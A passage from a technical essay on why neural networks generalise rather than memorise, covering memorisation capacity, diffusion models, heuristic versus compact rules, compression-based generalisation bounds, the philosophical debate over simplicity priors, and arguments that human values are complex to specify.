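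The two solutions may also depend on each other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied the character task in a two-layer transformer. A mixture of the two methods replaced copying. The network remembered a character's label but could use it only if that label appeared somewhere in the context. Copying and the mixed method used the same second-layer circuit, and only the first layer changed during the switch. Copying could not emerge quickly without the slower mixed method, which helped build the shared circuit. When the researchers put the exact image to be classified into the context, copying persisted. That fits the posterior-odds formula if an exact match removes the advantage in loss that remembering would otherwise have.

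### Two known candidates

Wurgaft and colleagues knew both candidate predictors before they fitted anything. Their formula describes how a transformer divides its behaviour between the two, but can't identify a third predictor that nobody has written down. They also excluded the start of training, when the transformers resembled neither predictor, and checked the outputs only on sequences from training tasks. They think extending the formula to the four strategies known for Markov chains would be straightforward.

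Variety can also be measured by more than the number of tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines it by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks occupy, and shows that such variety can let a model handle tasks that had zero probability in training. The benefit can depend on the type of learner. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192, with the total amount of data fixed, narrowed the gap between training tasks and new ones. A learner with a fixed measure of similarity became less accurate on the training tasks, while one that could learn new features mainly improved on the new tasks.

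All these experiments used small transformers and artificial tasks. For a language model, researchers would first have to decide what counts as a separate task in ordinary text, then find the competing predictors. Raventós and colleagues noted that it is unclear how to divide a text collection into tasks, and without such a division $D$ in the formula has no value.

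## 2025 and 2026: language models and image generators with more data than they can store

Researchers can't yet count the tasks in ordinary text, but they can estimate how many bits of it a language model stores. If the Bayesian account holds at scale, a model trained on far more text than it can store should rely mostly on general patterns. To test this, researchers have to separate what the model has learned about language in general from what it has memorised about particular texts.

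### Unintended memorisation

A model that completes a sentence from its training text has not necessarily memorised it. Asked for 2 to the power of 100, a model that can multiply may give all 31 digits whether or not they occurred in training. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore measure memorisation against a reference model $\theta$, which stands for general knowledge of the kind of text in question. If $\hat\theta$ is the model under study, its unintended memorisation of a text $x$ is

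$$\text{mem}_U(x) = H(x \mid \theta) - H(x \mid \theta, \hat\theta)$$

The first term is the length of the shortest description of $x$ for someone who has the reference model, and the second is the length for someone who has both models. These lengths are Kolmogorov complexities, so nobody can compute them exactly. Morris and colleagues estimate the first as $-\log_2 p(x \mid \theta)$. They estimate the second the same way, using whichever of the two models gives $x$ the higher probability. If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of $2^{-100}$ and the model under study gives it $2^{-60}$, the model under study has memorised 40 bits of it. If the model under study instead gives it $2^{-120}$, the estimate is zero.

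For ordinary text, the result depends on the choice of reference model, because more of the text counts as general knowledge when that model is better. Random strings avoid this problem because a model can only memorise them.

### About 3.6 bits per parameter

Each of the random strings had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 equally likely options, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Morris and colleagues trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of many sizes. The models memorised small datasets completely. On larger ones, the total they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which the researchers used as their estimate of the models' capacity. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

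One model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of 25.1 million bits. The table shows how thinly this spreads as the dataset grows.

| Random strings | Bits in the dataset | Most the model could store per string |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 million | all 704 bits |
| 35,650 | 25.1 million | all 704 bits |
| 100,000 | 70 million | 251 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 704 million | 25 bits |

The estimate is a lower limit, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the strings. It also depends on the task and how it is measured. Song and Ye found only 0.785 bits per parameter when their small transformers memorised random labels, and Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits for language models.

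The same team then trained models on 64-token passages of web text with all duplicates removed. As the dataset grew, unintended memorisation increased, then fell once the text exceeded the models' capacity. The loss on new text also began to fall at about that point, as in double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns. When trained on enough text, the models could complete passages from the training set no more often than passages they had never seen.

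They also tested how well an observer could tell from a model's loss whether a passage had been in its training set. They used the results to derive a formula that predicts the observer's score from the model's capacity and the size of the dataset, then checked it on larger models. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula predicted a score of 0.95 with 19 million training passages and 0.55 with 171 million, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The measured scores were 0.96 and 0.55. Memorisation per passage therefore also falls as the dataset grows in models of that size, although the estimate of 3.6 bits comes from much smaller ones.

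### An 8-billion-parameter model and 7 terabytes of text

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they estimate at around 7 terabytes, more than 1,900 times the model's capacity. Text compresses well, but even at a tenth of its size it would still be almost 200 times the model's capacity. The estimate may not hold for a model 400 times larger than any in the random-string experiment, but even if it were wrong by several times, the model couldn't store all its training text.

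This doesn't show which rules the model learns. Running out of space isn't enough to make a model learn a general rule, since the models trained on too many random strings had no such rule to find. It isn't necessary either, because small networks can learn modular arithmetic with capacity to spare. With a limit of 28.8 billion bits, a collection of rough special cases that takes a million bits would fill less than 0.004% of the space, so lack of space would hardly push the model towards a better, compact rule of a few thousand bits.

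The limit is on the total a model can store, so it can still memorise passages that recur. Storing a 1,000-bit passage saves nothing overall if it occurs once, but nearly a million bits if it occurs a thousand times, and gradient descent then adjusts the model to fit it a thousand times. The 8-billion-parameter model would have room for nearly 29 million such passages if it stored nothing else. Morris and colleagues found that carefully removing duplicates was extremely important when measuring how much text can be extracted from a model. Their low rates for large datasets therefore apply to passages that occur once, not to repeated text such as famous speeches or standard software licences.

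### Rules alongside facts

Some memorising is necessary, because many facts don't follow from any rule. A language model can form "jumped" by a rule of English, but it has to store "went" and the name of France's capital.

In 2020 Vitaly Feldman argued that even a classifier may need to memorise single examples, because many categories have a long tail of rare types. If each of 5,000 rare bird species makes up one in 50,000 photographs, a training set of 50,000 will contain, on average, one picture of each, yet together these species account for a tenth of all new photographs. A network that ignored unusual examples would get many of those wrong. Since it can't distinguish a rare species from a wrong label, it may have to store both. Feldman called this memorising, although a stored label can help with new photographs of the same species.

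Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, worked out when one model can both learn a rule and store facts. Each input is a long list of random numbers. Most labels follow a rule, which gives +1 if a certain weighted sum of the numbers is positive and −1 otherwise. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are random, and these are the facts. The training data doesn't mark which labels are random. The model must apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the random labels for the training inputs that had them.

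A linear model can't do both well, because weights that match the rule have no connection with the random labels. Farné and colleagues therefore studied kernel regression, which predicts a label by comparing an input with every training input. Some kernels correspond to a very wide network in which only the last layer learns. A simple kernel measures similarity as

$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

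where $\rho$ is the overlap between two inputs. It is about 1 for an input compared with itself and close to 0 for two different random inputs. If each input has 1,000 numbers, $\rho$ is typically about 0.03 for two different inputs, and $\rho^2$ about 0.001. The second term is therefore almost zero unless the model sees exactly the same input again, so it can store a fact with little effect on new cases. The first term combines many small overlaps with the training inputs, and these add up to the rule.

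The main result is that a suitable balance between the two terms gives perfect recall without making the rule any less accurate. For a model that minimises squared error, the balance is

$$\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

At this ratio, the model recalls every fact and applies the rule as accurately as any kernel of this type can with that loss. The ratio is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts and 5.3 when half of them are, but it doesn't depend on the number of examples. With a smaller second term, the model has to forget some facts to apply the rule as accurately. With a larger one, it recalls every fact but applies the rule less accurately.

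Even at the best balance, the kernel model learns the rule less well than an ideal Bayesian learner. With plenty of data, it needs about four times as many examples to halve its error, while the ideal learner needs only twice as many. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any network can match the ideal learner and also recall the facts.

They also trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, and mixed in 1,228 photographs of cars with random labels. They then kept the features each network had learned and refitted only its last layer. In a four-layer network, the version that did best on new cats and dogs still gave every car its assigned label. With random features instead of learned ones, the best version got a substantial share of the cars' labels wrong. The theory does not explain how training produces features that support both generalising and memorising. But the result shows that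 a network can learn a rule and memorise exceptions in the same solution, so finding memorised examples in a language model is not evidence that it has failed to learn a rule.

### Image generators trained on separate data

Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, also change from memorising to generalising as their training sets grow. Training adds noise to images and teaches a network to remove it. To produce an image, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. As Marion and Wu (2026) explain in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, a network that minimised its training loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images. A classifier, by contrast, can fit every training example and still do well on new ones.

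In 2023 Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of diffusion models on separate sets of images. With small sets, each model could memorise its own images, but with moderately large sets, the two models turned the same noise into nearly the same picture. Neither had been trained on the other's images, so the similarity could not come from stored examples. This similarity does not prove that the pictures followed the true distribution, because two networks with the same inductive biases can also make the same mistakes.

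Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, derived a condition for this change in an idealised model that predicts each pixel from a limited view of the noisy image, such as a small patch around that pixel. The model uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each training image is the source of that view. It then predicts the pixel as the average of its values in the training images, weighted by those probabilities.

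If the view provides $I$ bits of information about the original image and there are $N$ training images, the remaining uncertainty about the source is

$$\log_2 N - I$$

bits, as long as this is positive. Once $I$ reaches $\log_2 N$, the view picks out a single training image and the model copies from it. With 50,000 images, the boundary is at 15.6 bits. A view that provides 10 bits leaves about 49 likely sources, which the model averages, while a view that provides 20 bits identifies one. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large datasets and views with many dimensions.

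Doubling the number of images raises the boundary by only one bit, so a model that used the whole image would need an impossibly large dataset to avoid copying. A model that uses small patches needs far fewer images. Each patch reveals more as the noise decreases during generation, so the patches have to shrink. In one test, patches 7 pixels wide removed noise best. Patches 5 pixels wide left out useful information. With 15-pixel patches, the model restored a training image perfectly but did badly on a new one. The best patch size was close to the boundary, where the model uses as much information as it can without memorising.

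The theory also predicts individual pictures from real networks. Hunt and colleagues trained two common types of diffusion network on separate sets of images. Early in training, the networks' pictures closely matched the idealised model's, with a median $r^2$ of roughly 0.85 to 0.93. The match was best after about 10 to 30 epochs and then slowly declined. The theory leaves out other biases that come from a network's architecture or training, so it describes what these networks learn early in training but not later.

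### Early stopping and limited capacity

Another explanation is early stopping, which means ending training before the network starts copying. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, networks with four million parameters, trained on small pictures of faces, produced good images after about 100,000 training steps. They began copying after roughly 300 steps for each image in the training set. That leaves about 200,000 steps in which the network produces good, new images if the set has 1,000 images, and nearly nine million if it has 30,000. Larger sets delayed copying even when every step used all the images, so the delay is not simply due to the network seeing each image less often.

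The same study describes a second limit, a number of images that depends on the network. Above it, the network can't represent all the images and will not copy them however long it trains. The thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) reports that larger networks needed more images before they stopped memorising. Near the transition, some networks also repeatedly produced pictures that were not in the training set, which Pham compares to the false memories that arise when an associative memory holds too many patterns.

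Marion and Wu argue that practical image generators avoid memorising largely because their training stops early, since standard networks have the capacity to memorise. In their own runs on 2,048 to 16,384 photographs, larger datasets again delayed memorisation, while larger networks made it start sooner. They also found that a common measure of image quality gave almost the same score against training images as against new ones, even after a network had begun to copy, so comparing the two scores can't reveal copying.

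Marion and Wu think the open question is what networks learn before they memorise. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, 2025) gives one answer for diffusion models trained on sequences from an artificial grammar. The models learned deeper rules of the grammar as training went on, so stopping early to prevent memorisation can also keep them from learning some of the rules.

These explanations can work together, with the patch theory describing the general solution that networks find first and early stopping explaining why they keep it. But if early stopping is the main reason they keep it, longer training would eventually lead them to copy their training examples. Copying gives a lower training loss, much as a perfect list did for the transformers trained on a limited number of regression tasks. A preference for simple functions could then explain why networks find the general solution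 first, but not why they keep it.

### Collections of special cases

A network that can't store its data may still learn many partial rules instead of one compact rule. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual units respond to simple patterns, such as a number in a certain range, and each makes some answers more likely. Together, the units often produce the right answer without using a general method of addition.

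Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a compact rule in a transformer with 109 million parameters. They trained it on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Newton's law of gravity explains all these orbits with one formula, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to

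$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

To test whether the transformer had learned this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict forces, then searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not involve distance at all. When a simple method made the predictions from the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relied on piecemeal heuristics, which changed with the data.

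Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the moves of the board game Othello. When they trained the networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks seemed to have kept what they needed to predict the next move and lost other details. In a smaller test, the researchers gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) ten force values from each of five orbits and asked them to predict the rest. Most predictions were poor. The prompt did not say the values were forces, and much stronger models have appeared since.

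*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure with orbits to the design of the transformer. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each one by a separate symbol. The transformer had to learn from data which symbols stood for neighbouring positions, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that the network would learn to correct small errors.

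The new networks learned different things depending on how much of the orbit they received as input. A network given the last 100 positions represented the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly. A network given only the last two positions represented the gravitational force almost exactly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. Networks that received more positions made better forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

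This complicates the conclusion that a network without Newton's law has learned no compact rule. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and an ellipse is a short description that also works for new planets, though it doesn't help with questions about force. Which rule is simpler for a network seems to depend on its architecture and input. Liu and colleagues also inferred each rule from quantities they could read off the network's internal activity, which does not prove the network used those quantities to make its predictions.

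Extra training targets can also help. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict a planet's position and also report its angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The added target improved the transformers' forecasts of later positions. In general, however, the researchers found that better estimates of physical quantities did not automatically make long-range forecasts more reliable.

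The formula for the crossover point suggests why heuristics could survive even on very large datasets. Once heuristics predict almost perfectly, a better rule can save very few bits per token. Suppose, using invented figures, that the transformer needed 100,000 more bits to represent Newton's law than to represent its heuristics, and that the law saved only a millionth of a bit per token. The law would give the shorter total description only after 100 billion tokens, five times as many as Vafa and colleagues used. Nobody has measured the real figures for this transformer.

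## 2023 to 2026: whether a preference for simplicity is an explanation

Newton's law works for new solar systems because planets follow it. If planets moved at random, a network that preferred short rules would predict their positions no better than one that preferred long ones. The Bayesian explanation therefore needs a premise about the data as well as one about networks, and researchers disagree about how well supported it is.

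### No-free-lunch theorems

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all learning methods have the same average accuracy on unseen cases if every possible problem counts equally. With two possible labels, that average is 50%. In the Oxford group's task with seven yes-or-no values, for example, 64 inputs are left out of training. For each of these inputs, exactly half of the functions that fit the training data give "yes" and half give "no", so any answer is right for half of them. As Mingard and colleagues point out, networks with a strong preference for simple functions and networks with a weak one would do equally badly on average over all targets.

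Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that this average has little to do with real problems. It gives equal weight to every possible set of labels, and hardly any of these contain a pattern. At most one string of bits in a million, for example, has a description at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself. For $n$ random labels from $C$ classes, they proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $p$ needs an average of at least

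$$\log_2 C - \frac{K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log_2(1/\delta) + c}{n}$$

bits per label, where $K(p)$ is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity and $c$ is a small constant. With a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can lower the cost from one bit per label to about 0.99 at best.

Real labels compress much better than random ones. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on tables of data from many fields and on two photograph collections, then compressed the networks and added up the bits for the labels, the parameters and the decompression code. For most datasets, the total was well below the length of a plain list of the labels, so the labels were almost certainly not random.

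They also tested whether one preference can suit very different problems. They turned table rows, such as records of airline delays, into small images with one pixel per entry, and trained image networks on them. These networks detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but in these images neighbouring pixels had no special relationship. The networks still generalised well.

Language models showed a similar preference. When tested on number sequences generated from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from $(2+i)\times i$, GPT-3 gave each sequence a probability that fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. The largest version favoured simple sequences most strongly. GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, so untrained networks are a better test of a built-in preference. Untrained GPT-2 networks also favoured simple sequences, but the main test used strings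 of only ten symbols and measured simplicity by how soon a string began to repeat.

### Flexible models with a soft preference

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, built a general account on such results. Wilson, a co-author of the Goldblum study, recommends models that can express almost any function but prefer the simpler ones among those that fit. An example is a polynomial $\sum_j w_j x^j$ with the penalty

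$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

The penalty is larger for terms of higher degree, so the model uses them only when the data require it. A polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty of this kind produced reasonable curves for both simple and complicated patterns, yet it could also fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson also compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with unpenalised ones of degree 2 and 15. On three test problems, the penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both at every dataset size.

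Since even a polynomial can fit noise and still generalise from real patterns, Wilson concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did", in reply to the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper. The comparison is limited because Wilson wrote the polynomial's preference for simplicity into the penalty, whereas a network's preference has to come from its architecture and training. Wilson thinks the optimiser plays a minor part, and cites experiments in which researchers drew random parameters until the loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised competitively.

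### Guarantees from compressed size

Wilson's formal argument uses a theorem about training error and prior probability. Before seeing any data, give every function $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$. Let $\hat R(h)$ be its error rate on $n$ independent training examples and $R(h)$ its error rate on new cases from the same distribution. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function satisfies

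$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The proof starts with one function $h$ chosen in advance. The probability that its training error is below its true error by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. The proof then gives each function its own margin $t$, chosen so that this bound equals $P(h)\,\delta$, which makes the margin narrower for functions with a higher prior probability. The prior probabilities add up to at most one, so the chance that any function exceeds its margin is at most $\delta$.

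If the prior is $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the function's compressed size in bits, then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is $L \ln 2$. The table shows the resulting margins in percentage points, with a 5% risk of failure.

| Compressed size | 50,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 bits | 26.3 | 5.9 |
| 100,000 bits | 83.3 | 18.6 |

Like the 1987 bound, this one guarantees nothing for a memorised list of examples. Random labels from ten classes take 3.32 bits each to store, which gives a margin of 107 percentage points however many examples there are, and an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

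PAC-Bayes bounds, which include the Oxford group's bound from random sampling, extend the idea to a learner that picks at random among many good functions. Such a learner needs fewer bits because it doesn't have to specify one function exactly. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2022) used compression and a PAC-Bayes bound to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

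The guarantee holds even if $P(h)$ differs from the network's own preference, but a poor choice of $P(h)$ makes the guarantee loose. It covers only new cases from the training distribution, so a network that recognises water birds by the water behind them could still have an excellent guarantee.

### The best bounds for language models

The words in a document depend on one another, so they do not count as independent examples. One early generalisation bound instead treated each document as one example. Because language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, this bound required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which ruined their predictions.

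Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, used single tokens instead. For a slightly smoothed version of the compressed model, the loss exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

$$C \ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{loss from rounding}$$

Here $C$ is roughly the compressed size in nats divided by the number of training tokens, $V$ is the number of possible tokens, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. In the paper's worked example, the model has 20 training tokens per parameter and compresses to three bits per parameter, so $C$ is about 0.1. The bound then adds about 1.8 nats per token to a training loss of about 2. This means the model typically gives the correct token a chance of 1 in 7 during training, and the bound guarantees about 1 in 45, compared with 1 in 50,000 for random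 guessing.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, obtained tighter bounds by describing how a model learns instead of listing its parameters. They use two networks, a teacher that trains on real text and a student that generates candidate texts for its own training. A selection rule picks one candidate in such a way that the student in effect trains on a sample from the teacher. Anyone with the untrained student and the same random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the code needs to record only which one the rule picked. This takes approximately

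$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

bits, a measure of how much the teacher's predictions $Q$ differ from the student's predictions $P$. The compressed size is the total over all training steps. Prequential coding, by contrast, also has to encode everything in the text that nobody could predict.

With about 20 tokens per parameter, the new code uses around one bit per parameter and gives better guarantees than rounding to four bits would, even if rounding did no harm. For models trained on two billion characters of web text, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 to 247 million parameters. Guessing at random among the 96 possible characters would give a loss of 4.56 nats. When the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, the guaranteed loss at 247 million parameters was 0.26 nats above the training loss. These figures are per character, so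 they aren't directly comparable with the 1.8 nats per token.

Qiu and colleagues also found that, among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter codes. But when they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the guarantee was best after about one epoch, then worsened as the code grew faster than the training loss fell.

These guarantees apply to the student, which imitates the original model imperfectly. Like those of Finzi and colleagues, they concern fresh tokens in contexts from the training text, so they do not directly cover new documents.

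### Simple classes and simple functions

In August 2026 Sterkenburg and two other philosophers argued that explanations like Wilson's leave out a step. They begin with the classical theory, which says that if a class of functions has limited capacity, then with enough examples the training error is probably close to the true error for every function in the class. This holds for any distribution of data, so choosing a simple class doesn't require believing that the world is simple. But the theory guarantees only that the two errors are close, and both will be high if the class contains no good function.

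The classical theorems support learning with a simple class of functions, but networks that can fit random labels do not form a simple class. Researchers have therefore turned to the single function that training finds. They identify a preference, such as one for smooth functions or short programs, call it a preference for simplicity, and assume that simpler functions predict better. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that supports this assumption as the classical theorems support simple classes.

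A class of models can be much simpler or much more complex than its members. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone tested 100 million models on 20,000 examples and chose the best, its accuracy on those examples would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy, even if each model had billions of parameters. Conversely, the functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ each need only one number, $\alpha$, but together they have an infinite Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension.

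A single function's description length also depends on the language, as in the earlier example of a language with modular addition built in. Anyone who says that networks generalise because they prefer simple functions is therefore assuming that functions with short descriptions in the network's own "language" match the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the name Occam's razor makes this assumption look like an established principle.

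### Whether the compression bounds answer the objection

Wilson's theorem does give a guarantee for a single function, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this guarantee is strong only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. In their view, the link to generalisation therefore still depends on an assumption about the data. They add that the theorem is essentially a classical method in which a learner balances fit against the complexity of a series of classes of functions.

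This reply is only partly convincing. Once researchers have measured a trained network's training error and compressed size, the guarantee doesn't require them to assume that the data are simple. The choice of language affects how strong the guarantee is, but any code fixed in advance gives a valid one. Wilson also points out that a program for translating between two such languages would typically take at most kilobytes. Ten kilobytes is 80,000 bits, which is enough to make a guarantee based on 50,000 photographs useless but is negligible for a language model with a code of 100 million bits.

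However, like the bound for finite classes, the theorem holds for any prior fixed in advance, including one that gives a huge, irregular table a one-bit code. It therefore does not inherently favour short programs, or explain why functions that fit real data have short codes in ordinary formats. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their work, where the training curve shows that a model's complexity is low but not why.

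The bounds are also weak for networks that fit wrong labels and still generalise, one of the puzzles that started the debate. If 15% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong at random, a function that reproduces them all needs at least about 1.09 bits per example, which gives a margin of 61 percentage points for any number of examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out more generally that if new labels contain the same share of mistakes, even a perfect classifier gets 15% of them wrong. A network with no training errors must therefore have a gap of at least 15 points between its training and test error, so no theorem could guarantee a small one. Language models largely avoid this problem, since they train on far more text than they can store and do not fit it perfectly.

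### Where simplicity in the data could come from

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to justify the assumption, without endorsing any of them. One is to suppose that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, for example, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. This idea is too general to explain much about a particular dataset. The success of machine learning can't be evidence for it either, since that success is what needs explaining.

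Datasets may also be simple because of how people collect and classify things. CIFAR-10, for instance, contains ten categories that people chose and can recognise. This could explain some results on curated datasets, but it is less plausible for language models, whose training text comes largely from the internet.

The third option is to justify the preference separately for each kind of data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs have particular statistical patterns that deep networks are good at finding. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity preference of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but less suitable for tables. This doesn't contradict Goldblum and colleagues, because a preference can work reasonably well without being the best one. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this approach a retreat from a general principle, but it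 is the easiest of the three to test. It also fits the Boolean experiments, in which a stronger preference for simplicity helped mainly when the target was simple.

Defining simplicity by program length would not make the principle general either. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot run many short algorithms that would generalise well.

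### How to measure the missing premise

The explanation still holds as a conditional claim. If the data follow a function that is simple for the network, and the network's preference for simple functions is strong enough to outweigh the far larger number of complex ones, the network will probably generalise. Whether a particular dataset meets the first condition has to be measured.

Goldblum and colleagues showed that trained networks can compress the labels of real datasets. This is some evidence that the datasets have the simplicity this explanation requires, but the argument is partly circular. By Wilson's theorem, a network with a small compressed size and a low training error will generalise, so showing that trained networks compress the labels comes close to showing that they generalise. A stronger test would fix the measure of simplicity first, then use it to predict how many examples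 networks need on new datasets, including some on which they do badly.

Qiu and colleagues' code could provide part of such a measure. They trained models for one epoch on five billion tokens each of several kinds of data. Random strings and endlessly repeating strings produced very short codes, images produced longer ones, and text produced the longest. A short code alone doesn't show that data are easy to predict, because random strings also produce one when the model finds nothing in them to learn. The measure also has to include how many bits the model saves on the data.

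Transformers compress text substantially, even counting the bits needed to store the model. At one bit per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, storing the model takes about 0.05 bits per training token. Encoding a token takes 15.6 bits if all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary are treated as equally likely, but only 4.3 bits with a model whose loss is 3 nats per token. But this measures how simple text is for a transformer. Repeating the measurement with very different learners would show how much of that simplicity comes from the text itself and how much from the match between text and transformers.

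## Whether a concept that nobody can write down is costly to learn

Modular addition and Newton's law of gravity have short formulas, but nobody has a formula for honesty, kindness or a good life. If such concepts have very long descriptions, a network that tends to learn simple functions may learn something simpler instead. But a concept that people can't write down may still be easy for a network to learn, depending on why they can't and on what the network already knows.

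### Why people can't specify some concepts

Some concepts have no short description. A telephone directory is an extreme case, since no rule produces the numbers and anyone who wants them has to store every entry.

Other concepts can't be put into words, but a learner that already knows a great deal needs little extra information to learn them. Most people can recognise a friend's voice after a few phone calls, but they couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it. They already know how voices differ, so learning one more takes little extra information.

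In other cases people haven't settled what the concept means. In *Magical Categories* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long public dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a learner whether switching it off was murder, because nobody who labelled them would have needed to consider such a case. The goal of making AI follow human wishes is similarly unsettled. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that an AI that follows people's instructions differs significantly from one that follows their intentions, preferences, interests or values. More data can't show where a concept's boundary lies when nobody has decided, so where a learner puts it will depend partly on its prior.

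### The argument that human values are complex

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a machine that brings about any outcome its user can describe. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each correction makes the wish longer, until it becomes a table of judgments about every possible course of events. Yudkowsky concludes that the Kolmogorov complexity of everything a person would judge good or bad is finite but not small.

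*Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, divides its thesis into three claims: that human values contain many independent facts, that no simple principle such as pleasure can replace them, and that leaving out a small part can ruin the result. Suppose an exact specification of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes. An AI with only 950 might achieve nothing of value, for example because the missing 50 contained the requirement that someone be conscious to enjoy it.

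The article contrasts values with factual reasoning, which may have a simple core of preferring simple hypotheses that match the evidence. Humans evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes, but could later work out general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well in familiar situations may behave badly in new ones.

Under Solomonoff's prior, a concept that takes 10,000 bits to specify starts with a probability of about $2^{-10000}$. Any shorter concept that agrees with it on every label is more probable, both before and after the labels are seen. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky adds that people underestimate how complex their own concepts are, and therefore how hard it is to infer them from examples.

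The weakest part of the case is the claim that values can't be compressed. Arbital argues that very few strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened even to 990 bytes. That is true of random strings, but human values come from evolution, upbringing and culture. The same reasoning would suggest that the labels in real datasets can't be compressed, but Goldblum and colleagues showed that they usually can. A better reason to think values can't be compressed is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. It is hard to see how one short principle could produce all of them.

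Even if values are complex and take 10,000 bits to describe, that is a lot only for someone writing the description by hand. At an estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store almost three million concepts of that length. Arbital compares specifying worthwhile happiness to writing a formal rule that recognises cats in pictures. It calls writing such a rule impossible, but neural networks have learned to recognise cats from labelled examples.

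### Counting from what the model already knows

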